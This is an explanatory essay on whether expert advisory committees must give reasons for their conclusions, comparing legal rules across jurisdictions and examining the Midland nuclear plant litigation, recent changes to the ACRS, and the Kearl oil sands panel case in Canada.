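# When expert advisory committees must give reasons for their conclusions

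## What a duty to give reasons is, and why advice is a special case

A duty to give reasons requires a body to explain why it reached a conclusion. A statute may impose the duty, a court may hold that fair procedure requires it, or a body may adopt it in its own rules. The duty matters for expert advisory committees because governments and companies ask them questions that ministers and executives cannot answer themselves, such as whether a medicine works or a reactor is safe to run. The committee gives an opinion, and a separate decision-maker acts on it and is accountable for the result. Statutes differ on whether the committee must also explain its opinion, and quite often the law has no rule on this.

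A panel of engineers might advise a minister on whether the owner of an ageing dam may refill the reservoir. The panel could write only, "We have considered the application and recommend approval." Or it could write that it inspected the spillway and found it sound, that core samples from the eastern wall were stronger than the design required, and that it infers from this that the dam will hold at full water level. It might add that nobody has tested the western wall for thirty years, and that one member would wait until it is tested.

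Both letters make the same recommendation. The short one is a bare sign-off, which states only that the project may proceed. The longer one contains a reasoned conclusion, with the findings it rests on and the steps that lead from them to the result. A minister who has only the short letter must decide whether to trust the panel, while one who has the longer letter can see that approval rests partly on a wall nobody has sampled, and can order the tests or allow a lower water level in the meantime.

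### Three duties that are easy to confuse

People who say that "reasons" are missing from a decision about the dam could be complaining about three different failures.

The panel may have failed to explain its conclusion. Where a duty to explain exists, it falls on the engineers and covers their engineering findings and why those findings support refilling.

The minister may have failed to explain the decision. This explanation has to cover more than the panel's does, because the minister may weigh things that the panel never looked at, such as a water shortage in the nearest city.

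The minister may instead have rejected the panel's advice without saying why. A decision-maker's reasons for not following a committee's advice are called departure reasons, and the duty to give them arises only when the two disagree.

A legal system can impose any one of these duties without the others, but in practice they depend on each other. If the minister writes "I accept the panel's advice" and attaches the short letter, both the panel and the minister have signed but neither has given reasons. A minister who disagrees with an unexplained recommendation also has trouble giving reasons for departing from it, because there is no argument to answer and the minister can only guess why the engineers made it.

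Reasons also differ from records. Cane (2015), in *Records, Reasons and Rationality in Judicial Control of Administrative Power*, treats records as documentary accounts of proceedings, and reasons as officials' explanations or justifications for what they decided. Minutes of the dam panel would show who attended and who brought up the western wall. An open meeting would let the villagers downstream listen, and publishing the core-sample data would let a rival engineer redo the analysis. None of these would establish which considerations led the panel to its conclusion, since ten members can vote the same way for ten different reasons. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act, for instance, generally requires committees to meet in public, which is different from requiring them to explain their conclusions.

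In English law, as Cane describes it, reasons are adequate if they meet a minimum standard of clarity and explanatory force and address the substantial points that the people affected have raised. Australian lawyers have argued over the harder question of whether reasons need only be intelligible or must also be persuasive. The distinction matters a good deal for experts because a judge can find a gap in an engineer's argument without knowing much about dams, but has to start making engineering judgments to decide whether the argument is persuasive.

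### The default rules

*Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw 2007) compares the right to reasons in the United States and the European Union, while Cane covers the United States, England and Australia. The table draws on both and gives only the default rule in each jurisdiction, which a particular statute can change.

| Jurisdiction | Default rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires findings and reasons in formal, on-the-record proceedings, and a "concise general statement" of basis and purpose for rules that agencies make by notice and comment. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a court may uphold an agency only on the reasons the agency actually gave. | Cane |
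| European Union | Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes, within a right to good administration, the administration's obligation to give reasons for its decisions. | Mashaw |
| England | The common law imposes no general duty. Fairness can require reasons in particular situations, for example where the decision-maker has promised them or is known to give them as a general practice. Many statutes impose a duty. | Cane |
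| Australia | The common law imposes no general duty (*Public Service Board (NSW) v Osmond*, 1986). Statutes often do. | Cane |

The *Chenery* rule makes American law the strictest of the three systems in Cane's comparison. Where there is no duty to give reasons, a decision may stand even if its stated reasons are bad, because the result could still be right on other grounds. An American agency's decision cannot be upheld on other grounds, so the agency has a strong incentive to write its reasons carefully. The US Constitution requires less than the APA does. Mashaw explains that it does not require hearings or reasons for general rules, and that in individual cases it protects only interests that count as "life, liberty, and property".

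Australia has gone furthest in leaving the duty to give reasons to legislation. ACT Law Society (1989) describes two federal statutes that require a decision-maker, when an affected party asks, to set out the findings of fact, the material they were based on and the reasons for the decision. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 200*, the High Court has since confirmed that any such duty requires "no more and no less" than what the statute imposes.

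In *Osmond*, Chief Justice Gibbs held that natural justice exists to make the process of deciding fair, and he found it difficult to see how anything done after a decision could affect its fairness (quoted in Groves, Lee and Pittard 2012). *Reconsidering Osmond*, a later article, argues that the principles of natural justice give the High Court a solid basis for revisiting the question. Even if Gibbs was right, his argument applies much less to advisory committees, because a committee gives its reasons before the minister decides. The minister can still act on them, and so can the dam's owner if the minister shares them in time.

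### Why advice often escapes

The requirements in the table apply mainly to decisions and binding rules, and a committee that only advises makes neither. American law is the most detailed on the consequences of this.

To sue an agency under the APA, a challenger must normally identify a "final agency action". The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the Supreme Court's two-part test. The action must complete the agency's decision-making process, so a tentative or intermediate step does not qualify. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. A recommendation that is advisory and preliminary will usually fail this test.

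The APA may not apply to an advisory committee at all, because it covers only an "agency". When a body's status as an agency is disputed, courts ask whether it exercises "substantial independent authority". One trial court looked for investigative power and the authority to make final and binding decisions, and most advisory committees have little of either.

Some advice must still come with reasons. In formal proceedings under the APA, Cane notes, even a "recommended" decision must include findings, conclusions and the reasons for them. A legislature can also write the duty into a committee's own statute, as Canada's did for the panel that reviewed the Kearl oil sands mine. Without such a provision, someone who objects to the advice usually waits for the decision and challenges that. In English planning law, for example, an inspector conducts an inquiry and a minister then decides whether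 to grant permission. An objector can take the minister's decision to judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully.

Waiting for the decision still affects advisers indirectly. American courts examine whether an agency's discretionary choices are reasonable and adequately explained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). Under that standard and *Chenery*, an agency that adopts a committee's unexplained conclusion without adding reasons of its own has little for a court to uphold. A prudent agency should therefore ask its committee for reasons, whether or not the committee has a duty to give them.

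### When advice is treated as final

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1990s mark out where advice becomes reviewable in its own right.

*Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) concerned the census that determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. For the 1990 count, the Census Bureau assigned 922,819 overseas military personnel to the state listed as the "home of record" in their files. The choice moved one seat from Massachusetts to Washington State. Massachusetts sued, and a lower court found the method arbitrary and capricious, the APA's term for an unreasonable or unexplained choice.

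The Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether the method met that standard. The Secretary of Commerce reports the count to the President, who sends Congress the final figures. In the opinion of the Court (reproduced by FindLaw), Justice O'Connor reasoned that the Secretary's report had no direct consequences for the seats and was "more like a tentative recommendation than a final and binding determination". The President took the final action, and he is not an "agency" under the APA. Massachusetts objected that the President only did arithmetic, so the Secretary had effectively decided the matter. O'Connor accepted that the calculation was mechanical but answered that the President could still tell the Secretary to revise the census.

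The Court considered the state's constitutional claims separately, but nobody had to defend the counting method under the APA. A district court soon applied the ruling to a body closer to an expert committee, the Base Closure and Realignment Commission. In a dispute over the closure of a military base, which Justia records as *Cohen v. Rice*, the court relied on *Franklin* to dispose of the remaining claims against the Commission and two other defendants.

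*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) reached the opposite result. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency whose project may harm a protected species must consult a specialist wildlife service, which writes a "biological opinion" on the likely harm. The agency may then proceed as it likes. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the opinion was final action, and Niemeyer (2011) explains why in *Dow AgroSciences LLC v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, a federal appeals court judgment. An agency that follows the opinion's conditions gains immunity if its project kills protected animals. An agency that ignores them is "technically free" to do so but acts "at its own peril", because its staff could face civil and criminal penalties, including imprisonment. The opinion therefore has what the Supreme Court called a "powerful coercive effect".

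In *Dow*, the Fisheries Service had advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in an opinion that three insecticides would jeopardise 27 of 28 listed populations of Pacific salmon and related fish. The manufacturers complained that the Service had ignored better studies and had rushed, leaving important comments unanswered. The government replied that the manufacturers should wait until the EPA decided whether to renew the registrations, and a district court agreed. Niemeyer's court reversed. It reasoned that the EPA could not alter the opinion, and that if the EPA chose not to rely on it, no court reviewing the EPA's order would ever examine it, even though it would still define who had immunity. There was a real possibility that the EPA would not rely on the opinion, because it had already announced that it would adopt only some of the Service's proposals.

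The biological opinion in *Bennett* was reviewable because it had a legal effect of its own, changing who could be punished for what before anyone acted on it. Lawyers sometimes summarise the case as a rule that advice is reviewable when it is decisive in practice, but that is a little too broad. The Secretary's census report was also close to decisive in practice, yet it escaped review because it had no legal effect of its own. The Supreme Court also looked to legal effect in *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), where, as the Congressional Research Service explains, an agency's determination counted as final partly because it could give a landowner a five-year safe harbour from enforcement.

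Lower courts have not always been so strict. The Congressional Research Service cites several that look to an action's "practical effect", and one that treated an agency's findings as final because it was already clear what the agency would do next. So it is uncertain whether a court would treat a committee's advice as final if the minister always follows it but the committee's letter confers no immunity and imposes no condition.

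### What people claim for reasons, and against them

Most courts and commentators justify the duty to give reasons by its results. Mashaw points to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that an official deciding on a person's welfare benefits should state reasons, though not in a full legal opinion, to show that the decision rested on the rules and the evidence from the hearing. Mashaw thinks this defence leaves out something more basic. He argues that coercing people without giving reasons treats them as objects of power and not as citizens who can reason for themselves.

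His argument fits a committee less neatly than it fits a minister, since the committee coerces nobody. Its force depends on how closely the minister follows the advice. All the same, four purposes recur in arguments for making committees explain themselves:

- Better thinking by the committee: members who must write out each step may notice that one is missing.
- An informed decision-maker: the minister can see which findings carry the recommendation and what would change it.
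- Review by courts: a judge can check the route to a conclusion without redoing the science.
- Respect for those affected: people who bear the consequences get an explanation that they can understand and contest.

On the other side, cost is the objection with the longest legal history. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court made it part of the constitutional test, so that judges weigh the private interest at stake and the value of an extra safeguard against the burden on the government. Critics of American rule-making say that judicial demands for fuller explanation have "ossified" it, meaning that agencies now take far too long to make rules. Cane notes, however, that more recent empirical studies challenge that claim. Opponents of a duty on committees raise four objections:

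- Cost: written reasons take up the time of scarce experts and delay the decision.
- Judgements that resist explanation: an experienced assessor may recognise quality or danger more reliably than she can put it into words.
- Lost candour: members who expect outsiders to read their arguments may keep their doubts to themselves.
- Leaked information: an honest explanation can reveal trade secrets, patients' data or a weakness that someone could exploit.

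## The reactor safety committee and the Midland nuclear plant

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of outside experts that reviews nuclear reactor safety for the US government. A few lines near the end of a letter it wrote about two reactors planned for Midland, Michigan, led to a Supreme Court ruling on whether judges can make such a committee explain its advice.

Bazelon (1977), in *Nelson Aeschliman et al., Petitioners, v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, traces the committee's duty to publish to a scandal. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, allowed a company to build one despite an adverse report from its own safety committee, and kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee independently in statute. The committee had to review every application to build or operate a commercial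 reactor and report on the hazards, and its reports were public unless classified. The provisions Bazelon quoted do not mention reasons for the committee's conclusions.

Bazelon, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote its judgment in the Midland case. The court issued it on 21 July 1976, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Aeschliman v. NRC* (1976), although the published citation is dated 1977.

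### A letter with "other problems"

Consumers Power Company applied in January 1969 to build the two reactors across a river from a Dow Chemical factory that would buy their steam. The committee and the Commission's staff reviewed the plans separately, and in 1970 both provisionally concluded that the plant met the safety standards. A three-member licensing board would then hold hearings and decide on the permits. The applicant did not legally need the committee's approval, but Bazelon noted that applicants almost always made the changes the committee suggested and were very unlikely to go ahead over its objection.

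The committee's letter on Midland ran to five single-spaced pages, mostly devoted to half a dozen design problems and how to fix them. For example, hydrogen might build up inside the reactor's containment after a major accident. Consumers Power planned to purge it through filters after a delay. The committee recommended using another method to keep the concentration within safe limits, with purging also available. Readers could see from passages like this what worried the experts and what would satisfy them.

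The committee also said that it and the staff had identified "other problems" with large water reactors in earlier reports, and that the solutions should apply equally to Midland. It named neither the problems nor the reports. Yet its overall conclusion was that Consumers could build the plant with reasonable assurance of safe operation, provided that all these items received "due consideration." A reader of the letter therefore could not identify part of the basis for the conclusion.

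A coalition of environmental groups and the United Automobile Workers, which the courts called Saginaw, wanted to know what the other problems were. It sent the committee 337 written questions, demanded documents and asked to examine members under oath. The licensing board refused all these requests. It had admitted the letter only as proof that the committee had done its statutory review, and the Commission had said in another case that it would be inappropriate to probe individual members' reasoning. Saginaw's lawyer, Myron Cherry, later complained to the Supreme Court that under this approach the letter could have been a copy of the *New York Times*, as long as it had the committee's logo and the proper signature.

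### The appeals court's argument

Bazelon started from Congress's purpose in requiring publication. In 1957 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had wanted the reports public "so that all concerned may be apprised of the safety or possible hazards". It also believed that a well-informed public would be more willing to accept new reactors. Bazelon concluded that Congress had given the advisory committee two equally important tasks, advising the Commission and informing the public. He accepted that the letter's reference to "other problems" might have been good enough as advice, but found that it did not adequately inform the public, because a concerned citizen could not tell from it what other difficulties the design might have.

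Bazelon asked only that the committee give a short explanation of each further concern, in terms a layman could understand, and a reference to the earlier report that dealt with it. The committee did not have to make the detailed findings that a reviewing court needs, because the licensing board compiled its own factual record whenever someone disputed the committee's conclusions. Bazelon also agreed that Saginaw had no right to question the members. They reached their conclusions as a group, so none of them could speak for the whole, and courts do not ordinarily probe the mental processes of people in a quasi-judicial role. Instead, the licensing board should have returned the letter to the committee without waiting for a request.

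The appeals court therefore sent the permits back to the Commission (a "remand"). It also had other reasons, including the Commission's failure to consider energy conservation as an alternative to the plant.

The 1956 scandal supports only part of Bazelon's argument. The Commission had concealed its advisers' objection, and publishing that objection, even without reasons, would have solved the problem. The Joint Committee's wish to inform people about hazards is better evidence for him, since people don't learn much about a hazard from a letter that doesn't name it.

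### The Supreme Court's reversal

The Supreme Court reversed on 3 April 1978, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The judgment covered both the Midland case and a dispute over nuclear waste from a plant in Vermont. Justice Rehnquist wrote for all seven justices who took part.

He read the legislative history differently. He accepted that Congress thought publication important, but considered it subsidiary to the committee's main function of giving technical advice. On that view, the letter is mainly for the Commission, and the committee may use shorthand that the Commission understands. Charles Horsky, the lawyer for Consumers, had told the Court that the Commission and its staff knew the earlier reports.

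Rehnquist also denied that the committee had obscured its findings. The earlier reports were in the Commission's public documents room, along with every other report by the committee, and shortly after the licensing board's decision the committee drew up a list of its "generic safety concerns". This is a good answer to a charge of secrecy but a weaker one to Bazelon, who wanted the committee to say which reports it meant. The list also came too late for anyone to use at the board's hearings.

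The next ground was that no member of the public had asked the board to return the letter for clarification. But Saginaw had asked the committee 337 questions and received no answers. Bazelon agreed that Saginaw had chosen the wrong procedure, but that mistake hardly shows that it understood the letter.

Rehnquist's last and broadest ground was that he found nothing in the relevant statutes that let a court order the Commission to return a report, or make the committee explain each generic concern in lay terms. He thought the Commission itself might well be able to ask for clarification. The Court applied the same principle in the Vermont half of the judgment, holding that judges may not normally add their own procedures to those Congress has required. A commentary by the Environmental Law Reporter (1978) suggested that the decision could be read as an instruction to federal courts to give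 more weight to the agency's judgement in nuclear licensing, rather than decide the matter afresh.

### "Position, and reasons"

According to Rehnquist's opinion, the basic information due to the public was "the ACRS's position, and reasons therefore, with respect to the safety" of a proposed reactor, but not a full technical exposition. He did not write that American advisory committees need not give reasons.

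At the oral argument in November 1977, Rehnquist had seemed to favour a narrower view. He asked Cherry whether the statute required anything more than putting the letter on the record. Cherry conceded that it did not, but argued that Congress had wanted the committee to explain its position. The opinion, issued four months later, is closer to Cherry's view.

The Court did not rule in this passage that the committee must give reasons. It was rejecting a demand for fuller reasons, and nobody claimed that the Midland letter had none. The passage does help to explain why the Court accepted the letter, which stated the committee's position, gave several pages of reasons, and left out only an account of concerns common to large water reactors. The Court did not decide whether a one-line letter finding no undue risk would have been enough.

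The Court left the duties of decision-makers intact. In the Vermont half of the judgment, it held the agency to its own stated reasons, in line with *Chenery*, and told the appeals court to review the waste rule again in the ordinary way.

*Vermont Yankee* therefore limits what courts may add to a statute and how fully a committee must explain its conclusions. Its argument that authority was lacking does not apply where the legislature has required an explanation. A Canadian court applying such a statute reached the opposite result in a case about the Kearl oil sands mine.

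Bazelon and Rehnquist also differed less over what the committee should have written than their rhetoric suggests. Horsky mocked the idea of language intelligible to a layman, "whatever that means", but Bazelon had accepted the rest of the letter, including the part on hydrogen controls, as accessible to a "determined layman". Bazelon's standard required only a few more sentences and some references, which would have helped expert readers too, at least by saving them a search through the files.

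Rehnquist ranked the two audiences by giving priority to the committee's role as adviser, but the board that granted the permits had admitted the committee's letter only to show that a review had taken place. The advice had its effect earlier, when the staff and the applicant responded to it. People at the hearing had to rely mainly on the published letter to learn what the committee thought, and they could not question anyone about it.

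### Where the seven years went

Rehnquist ended by discussing the delay. Consumers had applied in 1969, the reports filled books and the proceedings took years. He wrote that nullifying all this work seven years later, because one report referred to problems discussed in others, "borders on the Kafkaesque". The case has come to represent the objection that requiring explanations delays technical review. That objection can be checked against the dates in the case, most of which come from Bazelon's judgment.

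| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1969 | Consumers applies for permits. |
| 1970 | The committee and the staff give their provisional approval. |
| 1971 | Seventeen days of safety hearings end. On the last day the appeals court, in another case, strikes down the Commission's environmental rules. |
| 1972 | The staff prepare an environmental statement, the licensing board sits for 14 more days, and it then authorises the permits. |
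| May to August 1973 | The Commission's appeal board affirms, the Commission declines to review the case, and the objectors go to court. |
| January to April 1974 | The Commission repeatedly refuses to reopen the case. |
| November 1974 | The appeals court hears argument. |
| April 1975 | The appeals court puts the case on hold until it decides the Vermont waste dispute. |
| July 1976 | The appeals court sends the permits back. |
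| April 1978 | The Supreme Court reverses. |

The committee's first letter took less than two of the seven years. A change in environmental law then forced a second round of hearings, and the case spent almost three years in the appeals court, including fifteen months on hold. None of the delays in the table came from waiting for the committee to explain itself. In 1970, the committee could probably have written a paragraph of references in days, and the board could have asked for it during the hearings.

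The remedy could take much longer. Horsky told the justices that the appeals court had sent his client back to the licensing board, with another round of appeals to follow. Cherry replied that the new hearings were nearly over and might need only six more months, and that construction was continuing. He also blamed the company's finances, saying that it had run out of money in 1974–75 while the plant's expected cost rose from about $500 million to almost $2 billion. Both men were advocates, and neither could isolate the effect of the committee's letter. The appeals court had also ordered the Commission to reconsider other issues, so even a perfect explanation from the committee in 1970 would not have saved the permits.

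The Midland dates therefore give little support to the claim that explaining advice is slow. They better support a complaint about late enforcement, when a court sets aside years of work over a gap that someone could have filled at the start. Rehnquist made a similar argument about agency hearings. If judges second-guess procedures afterward, which he called "Monday morning quarterbacking", agencies will protect themselves by using every procedure every time. Likewise, a committee that feared one cryptic sentence could invalidate a permit might pad all its letters, making them slower to write and harder to read. A licensing board that can ask for clarification early avoids most of these problems.

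### The committee since 2025

The committee still reports by letter. The letters usually open with its conclusions and recommendations, then give the background and discussion behind them. Members who disagree can add their own comments. The recent changes concern how much the committee reviews.

The White House (2025), in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in the 1970s, to cut the safety committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required. The committee's licensing reviews were to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected in Government Executive (2025) that the committee had expanded its membership and expertise to deal with new reactor designs and would now have to shed members. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel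 Trims Agenda After New Order* reports that by July 2026 the committee was applying the order to its own agenda and would do other work only if the Commission directed it to. In a letter published that September by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the NRC's chairman what role the safety committee had played in 27 rule-makings under the order.

The NRC wrote the narrower role into its regulations on 17 November 2026. As The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports, the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. It makes several changes:

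- The Commission no longer has to refer applications for licence renewal to the committee.
- The committee loses its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research.
- It can no longer recommend a new rule and receive a response from the Commission within 90 days.
- It must have at least seven members. The statute allows up to 15, and the committee has had nine over the past year.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defended the rule in a statement in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). He said it concentrates the committee's expertise "where it matters most" and helps the NRC make timely decisions. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, said the rule reflects the committee's mission. The NRC estimates the total saving at $16.1 million before discounting.

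The NRC is trying to save time by having the committee review less, not by shortening the explanations in its letters. When the committee doesn't review something, the public gets neither its position nor its reasons. Dropping the 90-day response also removes an occasion on which the Commission had to answer its advisers. Midland's "other problems" suggest a further risk. They were common to large water reactors, and a committee that concentrates on novelty may have less occasion to raise such problems. The Commission can still ask for a particular study, and Newsroom America lists emerging safety issues as still within the committee's scope.

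The House has passed a bill that would put the executive order's limits into statute, and the bill is now before the Senate, The Vanguard USA reports. If it becomes law, a later Commission could not restore the committee's wider role by rewriting its own regulations alone.

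## The review panel for the Kearl oil sands mine

The Kearl dispute was about one conclusion in the panel's long report, that the mine's greenhouse gas emissions would do no significant harm. Canada's Parliament had required the panel to give its reasons, so the court did not face the obstacle that stopped the judges in the Midland case.

Imperial Oil wanted to dig four open pits about 70 kilometres north of Fort McMurray, Alberta, and extract bitumen, a heavy form of oil, from the sand. It expected to produce more than 48,000 cubic metres a day (roughly 300,000 barrels) by 2018 and to stop mining in 2060. The work would damage fish habitat, so the company needed a permit from the federal Minister of Fisheries and Oceans. This requirement triggered an environmental assessment of the whole project, including effects unrelated to fish.

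### A panel advises and a minister decides

Under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act of 1992, a review panel assessed the Kearl project's likely effects, held public hearings and wrote a report. The fisheries department then decided whether to allow the project, with the approval of the federal Cabinet. Section 34(c)(i) required the panel to set out its "rationale, conclusions and recommendations", so the panel had to explain its conclusions. Parliament replaced the Act in 2012, but when the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency later amended an agreement for another joint panel, it kept this wording in the definition of the panel's report.

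The department could issue the permit if the project was unlikely to cause significant adverse effects, allowing for measures to reduce them. If significant effects were likely, it could issue the permit only if they were "justified in the circumstances". If a panel called a serious effect insignificant, ministers would therefore not have to justify it. Kruger notes in *The Canadian Environmental Assessment Act and Global Climate Change* (2009) that the department could perhaps have disagreed with the panel about significance but was unlikely to.

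Alberta's energy regulator and the federal government jointly set up the three-member Kearl panel, so it decided for Alberta whether to approve the mine but only advised the federal government. After 16 days of hearings in November 2006, it reported on 27 February 2007 that the mine should go ahead. The Act allowed Cabinet to ask a panel to clarify its recommendations. Cabinet approved the report that August, and the report still contained no explanation of the finding on greenhouse gases when the case reached court.

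### The missing step

Imperial estimated that the mine's greenhouse gas emissions would average 3.7 million tonnes a year, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. That equals the annual emissions of 800,000 passenger vehicles, or 0.51% of Canada's 2002 emissions and 1.7% of Alberta's.

In the air emissions section of its 2007 report, the Joint Panel recorded the Oil Sands Environmental Coalition's complaint that Imperial had no greenhouse gas plan for this mine, although some competitors had promised to reduce and offset their planned start-up emissions by half. The coalition wanted the mine to be carbon neutral by 2020. In its own views, the panel discussed nitrogen oxides, diesel engines and air modelling at length but mentioned greenhouse gases only once, listing "GHG emission intensity targets" last among six things it supported Alberta in regulating. It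 then concluded that the mine was unlikely to have significant adverse effects on air quality.

An intensity target limits the emissions per barrel but not the number of barrels, so it does not cap total emissions. Alberta was considering a limit of 40 kilograms per barrel. At that rate, a mine producing 100,000 barrels a day emits 4,000 tonnes a day and one producing 200,000 emits 8,000 tonnes, yet both meet the target. Total emissions may rise even if the target is tightened. If emissions per barrel fall by 10% while output grows by half, the total rises by 35%.

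The 40-kilogram limit was also Imperial's forecast for the mine, so a mine that met it would still emit roughly as much as the objectors were already complaining about.

None of this proves that emissions of 3.7 million tonnes a year are significant. The panel could have argued in its report that one mine's share of world emissions is too small to matter, or that equipment at the site would cut the figure, but it made neither argument.

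### What the court required

The Pembina Institute and three other environmental groups challenged the report in court. They could do this before the permit was issued, whereas American objectors usually have to wait. Kruger explains that the department could not lawfully decide without a panel report, and that objectors could contest the report's adequacy separately from the decision.

The Federal Court (2008) gave judgment in *Pembina Institute v. Canada* on 5 March 2008. The groups argued that the panel had given no rationale on greenhouse gases, rather than a weak one. This affected how closely Justice Danièle Tremblay-Lamer could review the panel's work, because whether it had given a rationale was a question of law that she could decide for herself. On whether the evidence supported the panel's conclusions, she would intervene only if the panel had been unreasonable.

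Imperial replied that the panel had the emissions figures and nothing suggested that it had ignored them. Imperial cited an earlier case to argue that courts should not insist on a particular form of report. It also said that commenting on intensity targets would draw the panel into government policy.

Tremblay-Lamer agreed that the panel should stay out of policy, but this strengthened the case for an explanation. The panel was to assess the facts so that ministers could weigh them against wider interests. Without the panel's assessment, she wrote, ministers would make their political choices "in a vacuum". If the proposed measures could not make the harm insignificant, the panel had to tell the ministers, who could still approve the mine if they found the harm justified.

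She argued that the decision-maker needs to know the reasons, whereas Bazelon argued in the Midland case mainly that the public does. The nuclear regulator's staff could at least interpret their committee's shorthand, but a fisheries minister was much less likely to be able to work out why limiting emissions per barrel would make the mine's total emissions insignificant.

The judge also considered deference, which means giving weight to an expert body's judgement instead of deciding the matter again. The panel had plenty of material on climate change, and she would have given its conclusions a high degree of deference if it had explained them. She relied on a passage by R. P. Kerans, who wrote a book on appeal courts. Canada's Supreme Court had approved the passage in 1997. Kerans argued that expertise "commands deference only when the expert is coherent", and that experts should be able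 to explain their reasons to a fair-minded observer who knows less than they do.

Kerans went further than the case required when he added that experts who cannot explain their conclusions "are not very expert". This is unfair to experts who make sound judgements they cannot explain, but a judge who sees only the conclusion cannot tell sound intuition from an oversight. The gap in the Kearl report had little to do with intuition, since the panel needed to compare a limit on emissions per barrel with total emissions and could have done that in a paragraph.

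Tremblay-Lamer required the panel only to "explain in a general way" why the effects would be insignificant. She thought it would be disproportionate to make the panel explain the science behind every conclusion in depth.

### Where the report survived

The groups lost on every other issue, even though the panel had left large uncertainties unresolved. The table gives four examples from the judgment.

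| Subject | What was uncertain | What the panel did | Why the court accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailings (waste from extracting the bitumen) | Nobody had shown that a proposed thickener worked commercially. | It noted the problem and encouraged a pilot project. | The thickener was an enhancement to technology already in use elsewhere. |
| End pit lakes (old pits filled with water, which would help clean it) | None would operate until the mines closed. | It asked for a physical test and more research. | There were decades left for testing, and the uncertainty did not justify stopping the project. |
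| Peatland | Restoring wetlands that accumulate peat remained unproven. | It approved of the restoration milestones in Imperial's plans. | Imperial would rebuild about 900 hectares of marsh, and the Act counted replacement habitat as mitigation. |
| Yellow Rail (a bird on the federal species-at-risk list) | Nobody knew how many lived in the area, which had 1,093 hectares of possible habitat. | It recorded the federal government's concern and recommended a regional review within two years. | The panel did not have the information for a fuller assessment. |

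On these subjects, a reader could see what worried the panel and what it wanted done. The court treated the panel as able to admit uncertainty openly and still meet its duty to explain, so the panel did not have to claim more confidence than it had.

The ruling on the Yellow Rail was generous to the panel. Tremblay-Lamer found the panel's treatment of the bird reasonable, though she acknowledged that it could have included more of the federal environment department's concerns, particularly that nobody could restore the bird's habitat with current technology. That concern bears directly on whether the harm could be reduced.

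The law firm Osler told its clients in *Court Sends Kearl Decision Back For Clarification Of Rationale* (2008) that most oil sands operators relied on the same or similar tailings technology, so this part of the judgment was important to them. It also advised developers to make sure that a panel has the information it needs and understands the rationale it is putting forward. That advice is sensible, but a possible side effect is that the applicant, who has the strongest incentive to do so, supplies the panel with ready-made reasons.

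### One question returned, and a permit lost

Tremblay-Lamer sent a single question back to the same panel, which had to explain why it concluded that the proposed measures would reduce the effects of the mine's greenhouse gases to insignificance. Since the error concerned one issue among many, she thought repeating the entire review would be inappropriate and ineffective.

The judgment had much wider consequences for Imperial. The minister had issued the permit on 12 February 2008, after the court hearing but before the judgment. On 20 March the fisheries department told Imperial that the permit was void. The company was already preparing the site, Petroleum News reported, and it went to court to keep the permit. Its lawyer argued that a permit about water had nothing to do with greenhouse gases.

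A second Federal Court (2008) judgment, on 14 May, went against the company. Justice Douglas Campbell reasoned that the report was incomplete without the missing rationale, so Cabinet could not lawfully approve it and the minister had no power to issue a permit based on it. The panel would have to finish the report, Cabinet would have to approve it again, and the minister would have to issue a new permit. Imperial asked the judge to use his discretion to let work continue, but he held that he had no discretion to exercise because the permit was void.

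Under this ruling, the minister's power to decide depended on the panel's reasons. This gives the duty to explain practical force, but it also means that one missing explanation can stop a very large project even when the panel has adequately assessed the project's other effects.

In *Just a Bump on the Road to Socio-Ecological Ruin*, the legal commentator Shaun Fluker warned opponents of the mine against celebrating the March judgment, because ordering a panel to provide a rationale does not mean that none exists or that the project cannot go ahead. After the mine lost its permit, he wrote in ABLawg's *Federal Court upholds nullification of Kearl oil sands authorization* (2008) that the judgment was proving more significant than he had expected. The mine still went ahead, as he had warned it could.

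### The additional rationale

One of the three panel members had retired, so the other two reconvened on 11 April 2008. They took no new evidence, and on 6 May they published the Joint Review Panel's *Addendum to EUB Decision 2007-013* (2008). Their conclusion had not changed. On greenhouse gases, they gave four main grounds for it:

- The emissions were "considerable", but there was "very little evidence" that they would cause a significant adverse effect.
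- Alberta's environment department had endorsed the 40-kilogram target, and its view deserved significant weight because it sets and enforces emission standards.
- Imperial had proposed twelve measures, such as generating steam and electricity together and planning efficient routes for its trucks. Most of these would probably bring emissions below 40 kilograms per barrel.
- Alberta was preparing new rules on greenhouse gases, which the mine would have to follow.

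The panel also explained why it left some measures out. It was confident in Imperial's company-wide energy programme but did not count it as mitigation, because nobody yet knew how it would affect this mine. It rejected the proposal for a carbon-neutral mine by 2020 because many of the problems of oil sands development were regional and not the sole responsibility of one applicant.

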